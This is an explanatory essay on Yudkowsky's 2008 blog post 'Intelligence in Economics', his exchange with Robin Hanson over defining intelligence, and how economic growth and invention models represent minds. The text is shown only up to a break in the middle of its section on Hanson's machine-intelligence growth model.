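# Yudkowsky's "Intelligence in Economics" (2008) and how economists model minds

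## What dispute was the post answering?

"Intelligence in Economics" is a short blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, published on 30 October 2008. Addressed to the economist Robin Hanson, it argues that economics needs a general concept of intelligence, since somebody has to think up a car before a factory can make copies of it. The post is hard to follow alone because it was the fourth Yudkowsky had written in four days on how to define and measure intelligence, and Hanson had been objecting throughout.

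Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, then a group blog. According to the Alignment Forum's reference page *Overcoming Bias*, they were the blog's main contributors, and it covered subjects from cognitive psychology to microeconomics, and occasionally AI. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and also had a background in AI. Yudkowsky worked at what is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

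Hanson and Yudkowsky are better known for the argument they began two weeks later, over whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, a process they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects that later argument. Its first chapter is dated 12 November 2008, and none of its 62 chapters is an October post. People who know the debate only from the book therefore miss the earlier exchange about what "intelligence" means, although Yudkowsky said at the time that the definition was an important part of their disagreement about the Singularity, the prospect of runaway progress once machines outthink people.

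### Counting intelligence in bits

The archive at GreaterWrong (2008), a site that mirrors Yudkowsky's posts, dates the first of the four to 27 October. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a way to put a number on how well something gets what it wants. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by the preferences of the mind in question. Find the outcome that the mind actually brought about. Then count the outcomes that rank at least as high, and see what share of the total they make up. The smaller the share, the smaller the target the mind has hit. Yudkowsky turns the share into bits with a logarithm:

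optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

If a program searches for a truck design, and only 1 in 2^40 of the possible designs is at least as good as the one it finds, the search has achieved 40 bits of optimization. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, someone picking designs at random would need around a trillion tries to do as well. Each further bit halves the share of designs that are good enough. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable for much less likely results, such as randomly shuffling the letters in a book until they match a Shakespeare play, which would take far more than a trillion tries.

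To make this calculation, an observer has to supply the mind's ranking of outcomes and a way to weight outcomes that vary continuously and so can't be counted. One reader asked how Yudkowsky would choose the weighting. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that nobody will ever calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and he meant it as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

Hanson raised a different worry in a comment under the post, asking what separates this quantity from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits and would address the point in the next day's post.

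In that post, of 28 October, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimization*. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists. The chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess, just as bees build only hives and beavers only dams, whereas a person can look at both animals and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which works across many domains, having designed both the bee and the beaver, but needed millions of real experiments to do so. To keep such a process from rating as highly intelligent, Yudkowsky suggested dividing its optimization power by the resources it used.

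### Hanson's production function

Hanson criticized the division. He told Yudkowsky to think instead in terms of a production function, a formula that gives the output obtained from given amounts of inputs such as labour, machines and materials. Economists call each separately counted type of input a factor of production.

A made-up workshop shows why an economist would object to dividing output by resources. Ten workers and five machines make 100 chairs a week, an average of ten chairs per worker. If the workshop hires an eleventh worker while all the machines are busy, output rises by perhaps two chairs a week. That increase is roughly the partial derivative of output with respect to labour, the rate at which output rises when labour increases and the other inputs stay fixed. An employer needs to know it before hiring anyone, and can't work it out from the average. Dividing by "resources"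 in general is even worse, because you first have to decide how many workers a machine is worth.

Applied to minds, the proposal is to model performance on a task as depending on hardware, running time, stored knowledge and various features of the software, and to work out how much each adds at the margin. Intelligence would then be at most one of those features. Hanson did not claim that this settled much. He thought it was hard to group many different tasks sensibly, and harder to say which features should be called "intelligence". He considered it difficult even to study how people's output varies with IQ from task to task, as researchers have done, and he saw no clear way to extend that work to arbitrary systems.

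Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (29 October 2008) takes up the proposal, concedes that dividing by resources is naive, and gives a counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but an 80-bit target is 2^40 times smaller than a 40-bit one. The second mind hit it with only twice the computation, so it is probably much better designed.

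Yudkowsky replied that a partial derivative also divides output by resource, only at the margin. That is true but doesn't help him much, because the derivative keeps the inputs separate and can change as an input grows, and a ratio of totals loses that information. Hanson had the stronger argument here, and Yudkowsky more or less dropped the point. He still held that of two minds with the same resources, the one that does better is more intelligent. Human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would far outdo biology, he wrote, so they rank above natural selection. This ordering is only partial, because it may not rank two minds when one does better but also uses more resources.

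### What Yudkowsky wanted from a definition

The same post also took the offensive. It lists eight criteria for a good definition of intelligence and asks whether economics can meet them.

Yudkowsky argues that a definition of intelligence must not apply only to humans. He imagines the Wright brothers working from a "Fly-Q" test, standardised on the average pigeon, that gives marks for wingspan. The test might rank pigeons well and still be no help in building an aeroplane, and he thinks IQ is similarly unhelpful for building a mind.

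The measure should also allow comparison between minds that want different things. The average utility a mind obtains can't be used for this because utility has no fixed scale. Adding 3 to all of a mind's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, doesn't change its choices. Bits of optimization power avoid this problem because they depend only on how a mind ranks outcomes, and neither change affects that ranking.

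An observer should also be able to recognise intelligence by watching a system, without first assuming that it has goals or what they are. Otherwise one could credit any lottery draw with the goal of producing exactly those numbers. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows an observer to credit a system with goals only if doing so shortens the overall description of its behaviour. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because no goal would give a shorter description than "it always lands heads".

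Yudkowsky expected production functions to have trouble with different goals and with observation. To write such a function, an economist must first define the output. This is easy for a chair workshop, but for an unfamiliar mind the output that matters is whatever the mind wants, which an observer has to infer from its behaviour. A clever enough mind may also ignore the task the economist was considering. Another of the eight criteria is that a definition should allow for creative shortcuts, such as a chess player plucking the opponent's queen off the board.

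Yudkowsky's own definition does not meet all of these demanding criteria. He would have liked an operational test of intelligence, but he says outright that his definition gives that up. The economists had to beat a measure that met the other criteria in principle but that nobody could apply exactly to a real problem.

### Why not use prices?

The argument about division rests on the point that one can divide only things that are fungible, meaning interchangeable unit for unit. Tons of steel and computing cycles are fungible, but ideas are not. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so every piece of information worth having is unique. Yudkowsky asks how much resource he has used, and how much he has produced, if he writes one essay by drawing on a thousand memories.

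Economists' standard way to compare unlike things is by market price. Yudkowsky replies that this only passes the problem of valuation to the hedge funds and other traders whose bids set the price: "A society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." An observer who rates a mind by the market value of its output therefore relies on the market's intelligence. Yudkowsky also cared about how smart a whole economy is, which prices can't be used to measure, because the economy itself produced them and a more capable one might value its steel and labour quite differently.

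This objection matters less for a single firm or program in a large market, which has so little influence on prices that they are an independent, though fallible, measure of its work. It matters more for systems large enough to set their own prices, or so strange that no market has ever priced their work. Yudkowsky makes a related complaint about evidence from wages. He asks how much you would pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund, to point out that data on the market value of IQ cover only the differences among humans.

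One could look for prices inside the mind instead. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had proposed a resource balance principle, by which an efficient mind gains equally from the last unit of a resource in each of its uses. If one more second of computing time would do more good in planning than in vision, the mind should keep moving time from vision to planning until the gains are equal. Expected utility then works as a sort of internal currency. This suits an engineer who is comparing algorithms for use within an AI and can assume that the AI is well balanced, but an outsider can't make that assumption. Suppose a mind values one unit of memory as much as two units of processor. Memory may really be worth twice as much, or the mind may be twice as bad at using its processor, and an observer can't easily tell which.

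### Ten million bits

The sharpest criticism of measuring in bits came from a commenter called Toby, who complained that Yudkowsky had given no precise examples and offered two. In the first task, a system has to output 10 million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only all ones or all zeros will do, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the 10 million bits must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Toby reckoned that millions of times more strings would pass, which makes the score lower. Yet the second task is hard, while a few lines of code solve the first. The scores also differ very little, because multiplying the number of solutions by a few million takes only some twenty bits off a total of about ten million.

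Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who sees the pattern at once, and who has therefore invented a very short program in their head without noticing the effort. A searcher who tried random strings against a black box, and learned only whether each was right or wrong, would find the uniform string harder to hit than a song. He concluded that what people find impressive is a more complicated notion, which he would build out of the simpler one. A commenter pointed out that this reply depends on the black box answering only yes or no. If it returned a graded score, the uniform string would again be much easier to find.

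Toby accepted the arithmetic and rightly asked for the next step, an example that measured intelligence and not just optimization power. His case shows that bits measure how rare a result is, not how hard it was to reach, and Yudkowsky conceded this in his reply. That leaves "efficient" and "cross-domain" to account for all the difficulty, and Yudkowsky had no formula for either part of the definition. Some readers were still unconvinced years later. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum thread, one commenter said the measure had little practical use and a misleading name, though another answered that it already implicitly takes computing costs into account.

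### Does the concept float?

Hanson answered the 29 October post with one of his own within about a day. He began by saying that people should reason as abstractly as they can while still knowing what they are talking about. He objected to "floating abstractions", concepts whose meaning is prohibitively hard to infer from how people use them, often because they depend on other such concepts. His examples were "proletariat" and "exploitation".

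Then he turned to intelligence. The order of the post strongly suggests that he suspected Yudkowsky's concept floats, though he did not say so outright. There may be no single number that covers very different systems, with very different goals, over a broad range of problems, but he did not object to looking for one.

He accepted that intelligence is a useful concept for comparing humans. One dominant factor explains much of the variation in how well isolated, well-fed, sane people solve problems, and it also helps explain success in the wider world, though even there IQ is one input among several. For computers, he thought it was useful to distinguish hardware from software, and that many concepts help distinguish kinds of software, but that "intelligence" is not among the best of them.

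Hanson mainly argued that anyone forecasting the next century or so should start with abstractions that have proved useful over long periods for systems like our world. These are biologists' concepts for ecosystems or, more plausibly, economists' concepts for economies. Intelligence had not been central to either set, though Hanson allowed that this could change if someone clarified the concept and then used it to improve those frameworks. He wrote that this might well be possible, but nobody had yet shown it.

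Yudkowsky took this as a challenge to show that a generalised concept of intelligence is useful in economics, and "Intelligence in Economics" is his attempt to meet it. His paraphrase is looser than Hanson's request, because a concept could help economists explain where car designs come from without improving their predictions about the next hundred years.

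## What does the post say intelligence has to do with economics?

Yudkowsky says he is not an economist and describes economics as it looks to someone who works on AI. He sees it as a special case of game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is special because some of the dealings are regular and repeated. In his example, three units of steel and one of labour make a truck that carries five units of grain between Chicago and Manchester once a week, and people can follow this recipe as often as they like. The numbers may change, but in an orderly way that an economist can draw as a curve.

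This works because steel and grain are fungible. Yudkowsky writes that if no two things in the world were interchangeable, nobody could compress the economy into recipes and demand curves. An economist would have to analyse every deal from scratch.

Yudkowsky thinks knowledge is in roughly this position because, as he had already argued, every piece of it is unique. Each act of producing knowledge is unique too, and no common unit measures how much a scientific paper adds. He suspects this is why an economist studying science would be more likely to count salaries or citations than to ask how much new knowledge a given amount of old knowledge and labour produces. He asked readers to correct him if economists had studied this extensively.

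A reader called James seems to have offered an introductory text on the economics of ideas. Someone, probably Yudkowsky, replied, praising it as an introduction for students but complaining that it gave no figure for how much scientific input it takes to make one discovery. Such a figure is hard to get because each discovery happens only once and nobody visibly buys the knowledge that goes into it. The writer of the reply did not blame economists for this, since it isn't their job to study a scientist's prefrontal cortex.

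### A truck with less steel

Yudkowsky then links his subject to economics in two ways. One is the role of intelligence in economics. Somebody has to choose how to put the steel together, and there are vastly more ways than anyone could try. A truck with only 100 yes-or-no design decisions has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, almost none of which would drive. A cleverer design may need less steel or labour.

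Some made-up numbers show what this does to the recipe. Suppose a factory has 600 units of steel and 400 of labour. At three units of steel and one of labour per truck,

trucks = the smaller of (steel ÷ 3) and (labour ÷ 1)

so the factory makes 200 trucks before the steel runs out. Then an engineer finds a design that needs only two units of steel. The same factory can now make 300 trucks, with no extra steel or labour, because the 3 in the formula has become a 2.

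The formula is still useful for the kind of marginal calculation Hanson had recommended. The owner can use it to work out that another unit of steel adds a third of a truck under the old design and half a truck under the new one. But nobody can learn from it that a two-unit design exists, or how much thought it would take to find. Somebody had already done the thinking that produced the 3, and an economist who uses the formula takes that thinking as given.

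The engineer's output is also hard to measure. For the same engineering work, the new design saves 200 units of steel if the factory builds 200 trucks and 10,000 units if it builds 10,000. Steel saved per hour of thought is therefore a poor measure of the thought, because it depends on how many trucks people want.

Yudkowsky sees intelligence in investment too, and perhaps in the economy as a whole, if it has organized itself in a way that earns a high return. His definition of intelligence requires a single ranking of outcomes, which an economy doesn't have, so he suggests inflation-adjusted money values as a good proxy. A day earlier, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he had rejected prices for this purpose, and he doesn't try to reconcile the two positions. One commenter said that the market is an optimizer, like evolution, but that it is a mistake to look for intelligence in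 it.

The other link is the role of economics in intelligence. Every design is unique, but Yudkowsky argues that the mental procedures behind designs are repeatable and use resources that can serve only one task at a time. An engineer working on the chassis can't work on the engine at the same time. A mind therefore faces the same kind of choice as a firm with limited steel, and Omohundro's resource balance principle describes how an efficient mind would make it. Yudkowsky says AI researchers rarely worked on such choices. They looked for one good algorithm, gave it as much computing power as it needed, and seldom had to decide which of five algorithms should get more.

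### Where the car design comes from

Hanson had doubted that one concept could cover very different systems and tasks. Yudkowsky answers with an imagined conversation about a car designer and a hedge-fund trader, who have different skills and couldn't do each other's jobs. They learned those skills at different schools, which different academic traditions built by accumulating knowledge in their own specialities. Yudkowsky says these traditions can all accumulate knowledge because they all rely on human brains, which grow from mostly the same genes. Adults differ because they have learned different things, but the learning machinery they started with differs much less, so he expects infants to vary less than adults.

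Yudkowsky argues that without brains there would be no schools, engineers or car designs, "and thus, no cars". The brain was in turn designed by natural selection, a simpler and less efficient optimizer than the brain. He concludes that one can generalise across fields by following the causes back far enough.

That is true, but it isn't enough to make his case. The car industry would also vanish without oxygen, and economists leave oxygen out of their models because every factory has it, so it explains none of the differences between factories. Brains that are much the same everywhere don't explain those differences either. Yudkowsky makes a better argument earlier in the post, when he asks why humans get a higher return on capital than chimpanzees. A factory staffed by chimpanzees would make no trucks, so the difference in brains clearly matters. This is also why he treats the role of intelligence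 and the role of IQ as separate questions. He thinks only a fool would deny that IQ differences play some part in the economy, but they are small next to the gap between species.

A commenter doubted that brains explain so much even then. He compared the brain to a bootloader, the small program that loads a computer's operating system. You can't learn much about what a computer can do by looking at its bootloader, because that depends on whether it loads DOS or Windows XP. Similarly, a human brain can load stone-age culture or modern culture. The objection is serious because people with brains much like ours lived without cars for nearly all of human history. Yudkowsky could reply that brains produced the culture too, but he would still need to explain how knowledge accumulates and why it sped up, which the post addresses only with the word "compounding".

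### What would an economist do with it?

In the most damaging comment, a reader accepts the whole causal story and asks what it does to "constrain your expectations about economics". The commenter wrote that if the concept of intelligence belongs in economics, it must explain something that standard approaches don't, or at least explain the same things more simply. The same commenter suggested that Yudkowsky could avoid this test because a theory meant for building AIs needn't apply to economics at all, and noted that economists get good results by assuming a perfectly rational human who doesn't exist. Somebody replied that it would be nice to have an objective measure of an AI's power, beyond how efficiently it builds a car. That may be so, but it is a reason for AI researchers to want the concept, and Hanson had asked how it would help economists.

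Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson seems to have replied. The truck example shows why the objection is hard to answer. Yudkowsky can say that the 3 came from a mind and that a better mind might find a 2, but not when the 2 will arrive, what it will cost or which industry will get one next, which is what an economist would want to know. Another commenter asked whether a human is more intelligent than an octopus on the ocean floor, and whether minds can be ranked at all. Yudkowsky had already partly answered this by conceding that some pairs of minds may have no ranking.

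The most concrete attempt to apply the idea came from a reader in 2012, when members of the forum LessWrong were going through Yudkowsky's old posts in order. The reader wrote that economists tend to treat cars as interchangeable and to assume that anyone can hire the expertise to build a standard one at about the same price. Yet some brands sell at a premium for decades. When Cadillac tried to win Mercedes's customers, it built a very different car, and the reader asked what had stopped it from building one that buyers considered as good. If design skill is scarce and hard to copy, premiums should last. But the reader had no measure of design skill apart from the premium, so the explanation is circular unless someone finds another measure.

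The reader puts a number on the second case, investing, which the reader thought Yudkowsky had left out, though the post mentions it briefly. Each time an investor's money doubles relative to the market, the investor has in effect extracted one bit of information from the noise. The reader estimates that the best investors beat the market by at most 25 per cent a year, which is about a third of a bit (log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32). Over 50 years, that adds up to about 16 bits, or two bytes, and a fortune some 70,000 times what the market would have returned.

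It is striking that as little as 16 bits of information could be worth so much. A gambler who wins 16 fair double-or-nothing bets in a row also gets 16 bits, and about one gambler in 65,000 does this by luck. The reader knew that defenders of efficient markets explain star investors this way, as the luckiest of a large crowd, and replied that professionals as a class outperform amateurs, but had no source to hand. The number of bits is the same for skill and for luck, so it can't show which one explains an investor's success.

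### Minds as economies

One of the 2008 commenters thought the interesting connection was in the work of Eric Baum and David Wolpert. Billions of neurons, each with little information and computing capacity, somehow add up to a mind, much as people who couldn't individually make a pencil form an economy that does. This goes well beyond Yudkowsky's second link, that a mind must budget its resources, because Baum built programs in which the mind consists of traders.

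Baum set out the idea in a 1998 paper. *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), the Emergent Epistemology Salon discussion group's notes on that paper, reprints part of the abstract. Baum held that rational agents will work together on a problem only under the right rules. He offered a result analogous to the first theorem of welfare economics, which says that under certain conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. He also conjectured that a simulated economy could learn to behave well starting from agents that know little.

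*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber) describes how Baum's program, the Hayek machine, works. Each agent has a bid, one action, and a rule for when to act. At every step the program auctions the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, takes its action, and collects any reward from the task plus the next winner's bid.

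Say a task takes three moves and pays 100 at the end, and three agents bid 20, 50 and 80 for their turns. The first pays 20 and receives 50, the second pays 50 and receives 80, and the third pays 80 and receives 100. All three profit, although only the last one receives the reward directly. If the second agent makes a useless move, no agent will buy the next turn, and the second agent loses the 50 it paid. Rich agents produce offspring with similar rules, and the program removes useless agents.

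John Holland came up with the idea of passing payments back along a chain. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber then added a rule that agents can't create money, and Baum added strict property rights. Inflation can occur without Schmidhuber's rule, and without strict property rights an agent can get rich from actions that don't help with the task.

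Kwee and his co-authors had trouble getting the machine to work. Their test task was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks. When they put in five rules that Baum and a colleague had reported as a complete solution, the program built stacks 30 blocks high within 1,000 attempts. When it had to find the rules itself, it usually got stuck at a height of five. It did learn to find its way through a small maze that required one bit of memory, and by then only eight of more than 1,000 agents were left.

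Wolpert was less attached to markets than the commenter's summary suggests. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) start with a goal for the whole system and ask what reward to give each agent so that agents pursuing their own rewards achieve it. Engineers who design the agents can choose what the agents want, so they don't need the auctions that economists use to get honest answers from people. Trading with money helps achieve some goals and must hinder others, since a designer could always set the opposite goal. An economy has no built-in goal, but an observer can declare one, such as average GDP over time. Yudkowsky did much the same when he proposed money values as a proxy.

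Another commenter objected that brain cells are clones of each other and have no reason to compete, so a brain is more like an ant colony than a capitalist economy. Someone replied that economies are striking for how much people cooperate in them, through the division of labour. But Baum's program and Wolpert's theory are ways to build a system that solves problems, and neither depends on the brain being a market. Experiments are needed to find out whether they work.

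Recent experiments have gone better than those with stacked blocks. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced Baum's simple rules with language models that have narrow roles, such as planning or checking, and let them bid for turns. On a set of mathematics problems, a population built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent correct in its best run, but the average across runs was 43.9 per cent. The same model working alone without restrictions got 51.9 per cent. On questions about company finances, the market raised the score from 45 to 60 per cent, while agents that debated without trading got 50 per cent.

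All the agents in such a population run on one unchanging language model and differ only in their instructions, bids and wealth. This resembles Yudkowsky's picture of many professions relying on one kind of brain. The market determines which agent acts and which instructions survive, but the language model produces the reasoning. These results support his second link, that economic ideas are useful inside a mind, but they don't answer Hanson's challenge.

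### What the post says about AI

Yudkowsky makes no forecast about AI in the post. He gives no dates, doesn't discuss machines that improve themselves, and doesn't say what would happen to the economy if something other than a human brain designed the trucks. He comes closest in the last line, where he asks which part of "efficient cross-domain optimization" should apply only to humans.

Some of his readers went further. The commenter with the bootloader thought that a machine with more resources than a brain could absorb more human culture to start with, but would not have had more experience than all of humanity, so extra processing power might not be enough for a sudden takeoff. Another imagined an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, set to work on itself. If the first round adds a speed-up of r and each later round adds r times as much as the one before,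 the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is one half, the compiler ends up twice as fast. As r approaches 1, the total speedup grows without limit. The commenter wrote that software in 2008 showed no such growth, and that the tricks worked once, helped a little the second time and made things worse the third. He thought the outcome depended on whether intelligence is one thing that a program can keep adding to or a collection of unrelated improvements that each work only once.

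## Where do minds appear in economists' models?

Yudkowsky asked readers to correct him if economists already studied how people produce knowledge. Economists had been studying it for decades. It is harder to say whether they take intelligence for granted, because their models include minds in several roles and leave out something different in each.

### Minds that choose

The mind that economists use most often is a person making a choice. In the standard model, this person knows which actions are available and how likely each outcome is under each action, and puts a number called utility on every outcome. They then pick the action with the highest expected utility:

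expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

An even chance of 100 units of utility or nothing has an expected utility of 50, so the person prefers it to a guaranteed 40.

People in such a model can differ in what they want and what they know, but they never miss the best action because it is hard to work out. Someone choosing among the 2^100 possible designs for a truck finds the best one instantly and without effort, so the model can't represent differences in skill between engineers.

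Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and AI, objected to this long before Yudkowsky. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people make, or can make, these calculations when they face complicated choices. He proposed treating a person's limited computing capacity as a constraint on the choice, much as limited money is. Economists now call this approach bounded rationality.

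In one of Simon's simplified procedures, the chooser sorts outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and looks for an action that leads to a satisfactory one. A house seller who considers $15,000 acceptable can take the first offer that reaches it, without working out what every later buyer might pay. Simon also tried the idea on chess, where eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10^24 ways. By looking only for sequences of moves that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

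This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from economics, since it explains how a mind with little computing capacity can still choose well. But economists were slow to accept it as economics. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Edward Mason, Fritz Machlup and Milton Friedman had placed such work "outside the Pale" of the subject. He also wrote in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* that no American doctoral programme in economics seemed to require students to master the psychological literature on rational choice.

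Behavioural economists have since studied many ways in which people depart from full rationality. But Brunnermeier (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that people in benchmark models usually still share one description of the possible states of the world, the available actions and their consequences. He argues that AI agents may break this assumption by acting on concepts that the humans they trade with can't translate. His example is a move by the program AlphaGo, the 37th in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, that commentators at first thought was a mistake. His proposal makes differences between minds matter to an economic model, but it concerns trust and trading, not where inventions come from.

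### Minds that work

Economists do allow for differences in skill among workers. They call skill human capital, and a common way to include it is to multiply the number of workers by it:

output = F(capital, skill per worker × number of workers)

Suppose each year of schooling makes a worker 10 per cent more productive. Someone with 12 years of schooling then counts as 1.1^12, or about 3.1, unschooled workers. Economists have to estimate the actual percentage from data, usually on wages.

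Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) measures human capital in years of education and training, and separates it from knowledge that outlives its owner. The ability to add is human capital because it is tied to one person's body. A person who can add can't work in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

Human capital works well for comparing an apprentice with a master, but it assumes a brain that can learn. A chimpanzee could spend 12 years in a classroom without learning what a human would, so human capital has the same limitation that Yudkowsky saw in data on wages.

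### Minds that invent

The economist Robert Solow is responsible for the best evidence that economics takes invention for granted. In his growth model of the 1950s, output depends on capital K, labour L and a productivity term A:

Y = A × F(K, L)

In these terms, the truck design that needed less steel raised the factory's A by half.

To measure A for a whole country, an economist takes output growth and subtracts the part that comes from added capital and labour. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 points unexplained. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, Solow (1957) joked that one needs more than the usual "willing suspension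 of disbelief" to take such a formula seriously for a whole economy.

The remainder was large. Romer recalls that economists in the 1950s attributed almost all the growth in American output per hour to technological change, though later estimates gave more of it to capital and labour. Yet Solow's model doesn't explain why A grows; the economist supplies the growth rate. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a history of research on invention, notes that Solow knew the economy might affect this rate.

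Economists tried to explain how knowledge grows long before 2008. Romer traces parts of his theory to Joseph Schumpeter in 1942. Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1962 that knowledge grows as a side effect of building machines, and in Karl Shell's 1966 model the government pays for it. In Romer's 1990 model, firms pay researchers for new designs because a patent lets them recover the cost. By 2007 a web page called *Knowledge and Intelligence as Factors of Production* listed readings, though its compiler described it as an inadequate placeholder.

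Romer also starts from the fact that a second copy of a file adds almost nothing, which Yudkowsky thought made knowledge so awkward for economists. He imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive. With 20,000 hours, it could have designed a 30-megabyte drive for the same factory to make. If the firm doubles its factories, workers and engineering hours, it makes twice as many drives and each holds 50% more, so it produces three times as much storage. Both factories use the same design, which economists call a nonrival good because one person's use of it doesn't get in the way of anyone else's.

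Yudkowsky doubted that knowledge had a common unit, and Romer supplied one by counting designs. This works because each design in the model is for a new kind of machine that is as useful as any other and never makes an older one obsolete. Romer acknowledges that this is unrealistic. He made pieces of knowledge countable by assuming away most of the differences between them, so Yudkowsky's problem remains. But Yudkowsky was wrong to suspect that economists would avoid asking how much new knowledge comes from a given amount of old knowledge and labour, since Romer had written an equation for it.

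### The idea production function

Economists now usually write that equation in a more general form, which comes from Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

The left side is the rate at which new ideas arrive. On the right:

- L is the number of researchers.
- A is the stock of existing ideas, or the productivity that comes from them.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is less than 1, they produce less than twice as many, for instance because some duplicate each other's work.
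- φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If it is positive, they help. If it is negative, earlier researchers have already taken the easy ones.
- δ (delta) is a constant that covers everything else.

Romer's version sets λ and φ to 1 and uses researchers' human capital instead of their number. Dividing both sides by A then gives a growth rate of δL, so an economy that doubles its research effort doubles its growth rate for good. Jones pointed out that the history of industrialised economies doesn't fit this. He proposed a φ below 1, which makes the growth rate δL^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). This can stay constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^(1−φ). If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the long-run growth rate g is therefore

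g = λn ÷ (1 − φ)

With λ = 1, φ = ½ and 1 per cent more researchers each year, productivity grows by 2 per cent a year.

The formula has no symbol for how good the researchers are. Suppose every researcher becomes able to do the work of two. Then

δ (2L)^λ A^φ = (2^λ δ) L^λ A^φ

so the improvement disappears into the constant. Someone who sees only that δ has risen can't tell whether the researchers became cleverer or got better laboratories. Nor does δ appear in the formula for g. In Jones's model, a single improvement in everyone's research ability raises the level of productivity but leaves its long-run growth rate where it was.

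Romer measures human capital by years of education, not ability, so it doesn't represent intelligence in his model. He writes that a college-educated engineer today has the same human capital as one a century ago, and is more productive only because more knowledge is available.

Yudkowsky's charge does hold here. Like the 3 in the truck factory, the constant δ records how well some thinking went without explaining why. Economists do care about talent. In a summary of his own research, Jones mentions "finding new Einsteins", the gifted people who never became researchers because China and India were poor or because barriers kept women from inventing. But finding them means hiring more people of a kind that already exists, and doesn't explain what an Einstein does differently.

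### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The formula did at least give economists something to measure. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They report that keeping up the doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was. They found research effort rising and productivity falling everywhere else they looked.

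A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had said that the economics of ideas lacked this kind of figure. It came 12 years after the post, and it counts doublings of chip density, not discoveries. Yudkowsky was also right that economists would get it by counting salaries. Bloom and his co-authors calculate an effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

They conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, which fits Jones's φ below 1. In principle, less able researchers or more duplicated work could produce much the same decline in output per researcher. It is hard to believe that chip engineers became 18 times worse at their jobs, so they are probably right about chips. With a smaller decline, the explanations would be much harder to tell apart.

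### Too many combinations

The idea production function also leaves out how people turn old ideas into new ones. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models this as pairing. With n ideas there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 1,000 give 499,500. Soon there are more pairs than anyone has the resources to try. Growth then depends on how many pairs people can develop into something usable, rather than on how many exist.

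Yudkowsky made nearly the same point with his trucks, and economists had already seen the difficulty it raises. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof responded to one such calculation by asking "how many of them are like chicken ice cream?"

Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, models the productivity of each combination, or recipe, as a random draw. He remarks that the most advanced growth models had largely left combinations out. If the chance of a very good draw falls off exponentially, the best recipe improves only slowly as people try more of them. With an average productivity of 1, for example, one recipe in a thousand reaches 6.9 or better and one in a million reaches 13.8, so people have to try a thousand times as many recipes to double the best productivity from 6.9 to 13.8.

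These numbers are closely related to Yudkowsky's bits of optimization power. Each time the share of recipes at least as good as the best one found halves, the best recipe's productivity rises by about 0.69. A growth economist can therefore use something very like his measure without a theory of minds. But the researchers in Jones's model don't know which recipes are worth trying, whereas Simon could ignore nearly all of 10^24 possibilities when playing chess. The models of invention leave out this ability to skip bad options, which is a large part of what makes one inventor better than another.

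### Minds that are machines

Hanson put artificial minds into a growth model ten years before he argued with Yudkowsky about the word "intelligence". He announced his paper on the model on a mailing list on 30 September 1998. Yudkowsky replied the next day, but he left aside his "personal objections" and recommended someone else's arguments about nanotechnology.

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts with a production function like Solow's but with ordinary computers as a separate input. He then defines labour as the sum of human workers (H) and machines that can replace them (U), so L = H + U. While the machines are too expensive, U is zero and labour grows only as fast as the population. Once they are cheap enough, firms can buy as much labour as they want, at a price that falls as fast as the price of computers.

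In the model, the growth rate equals

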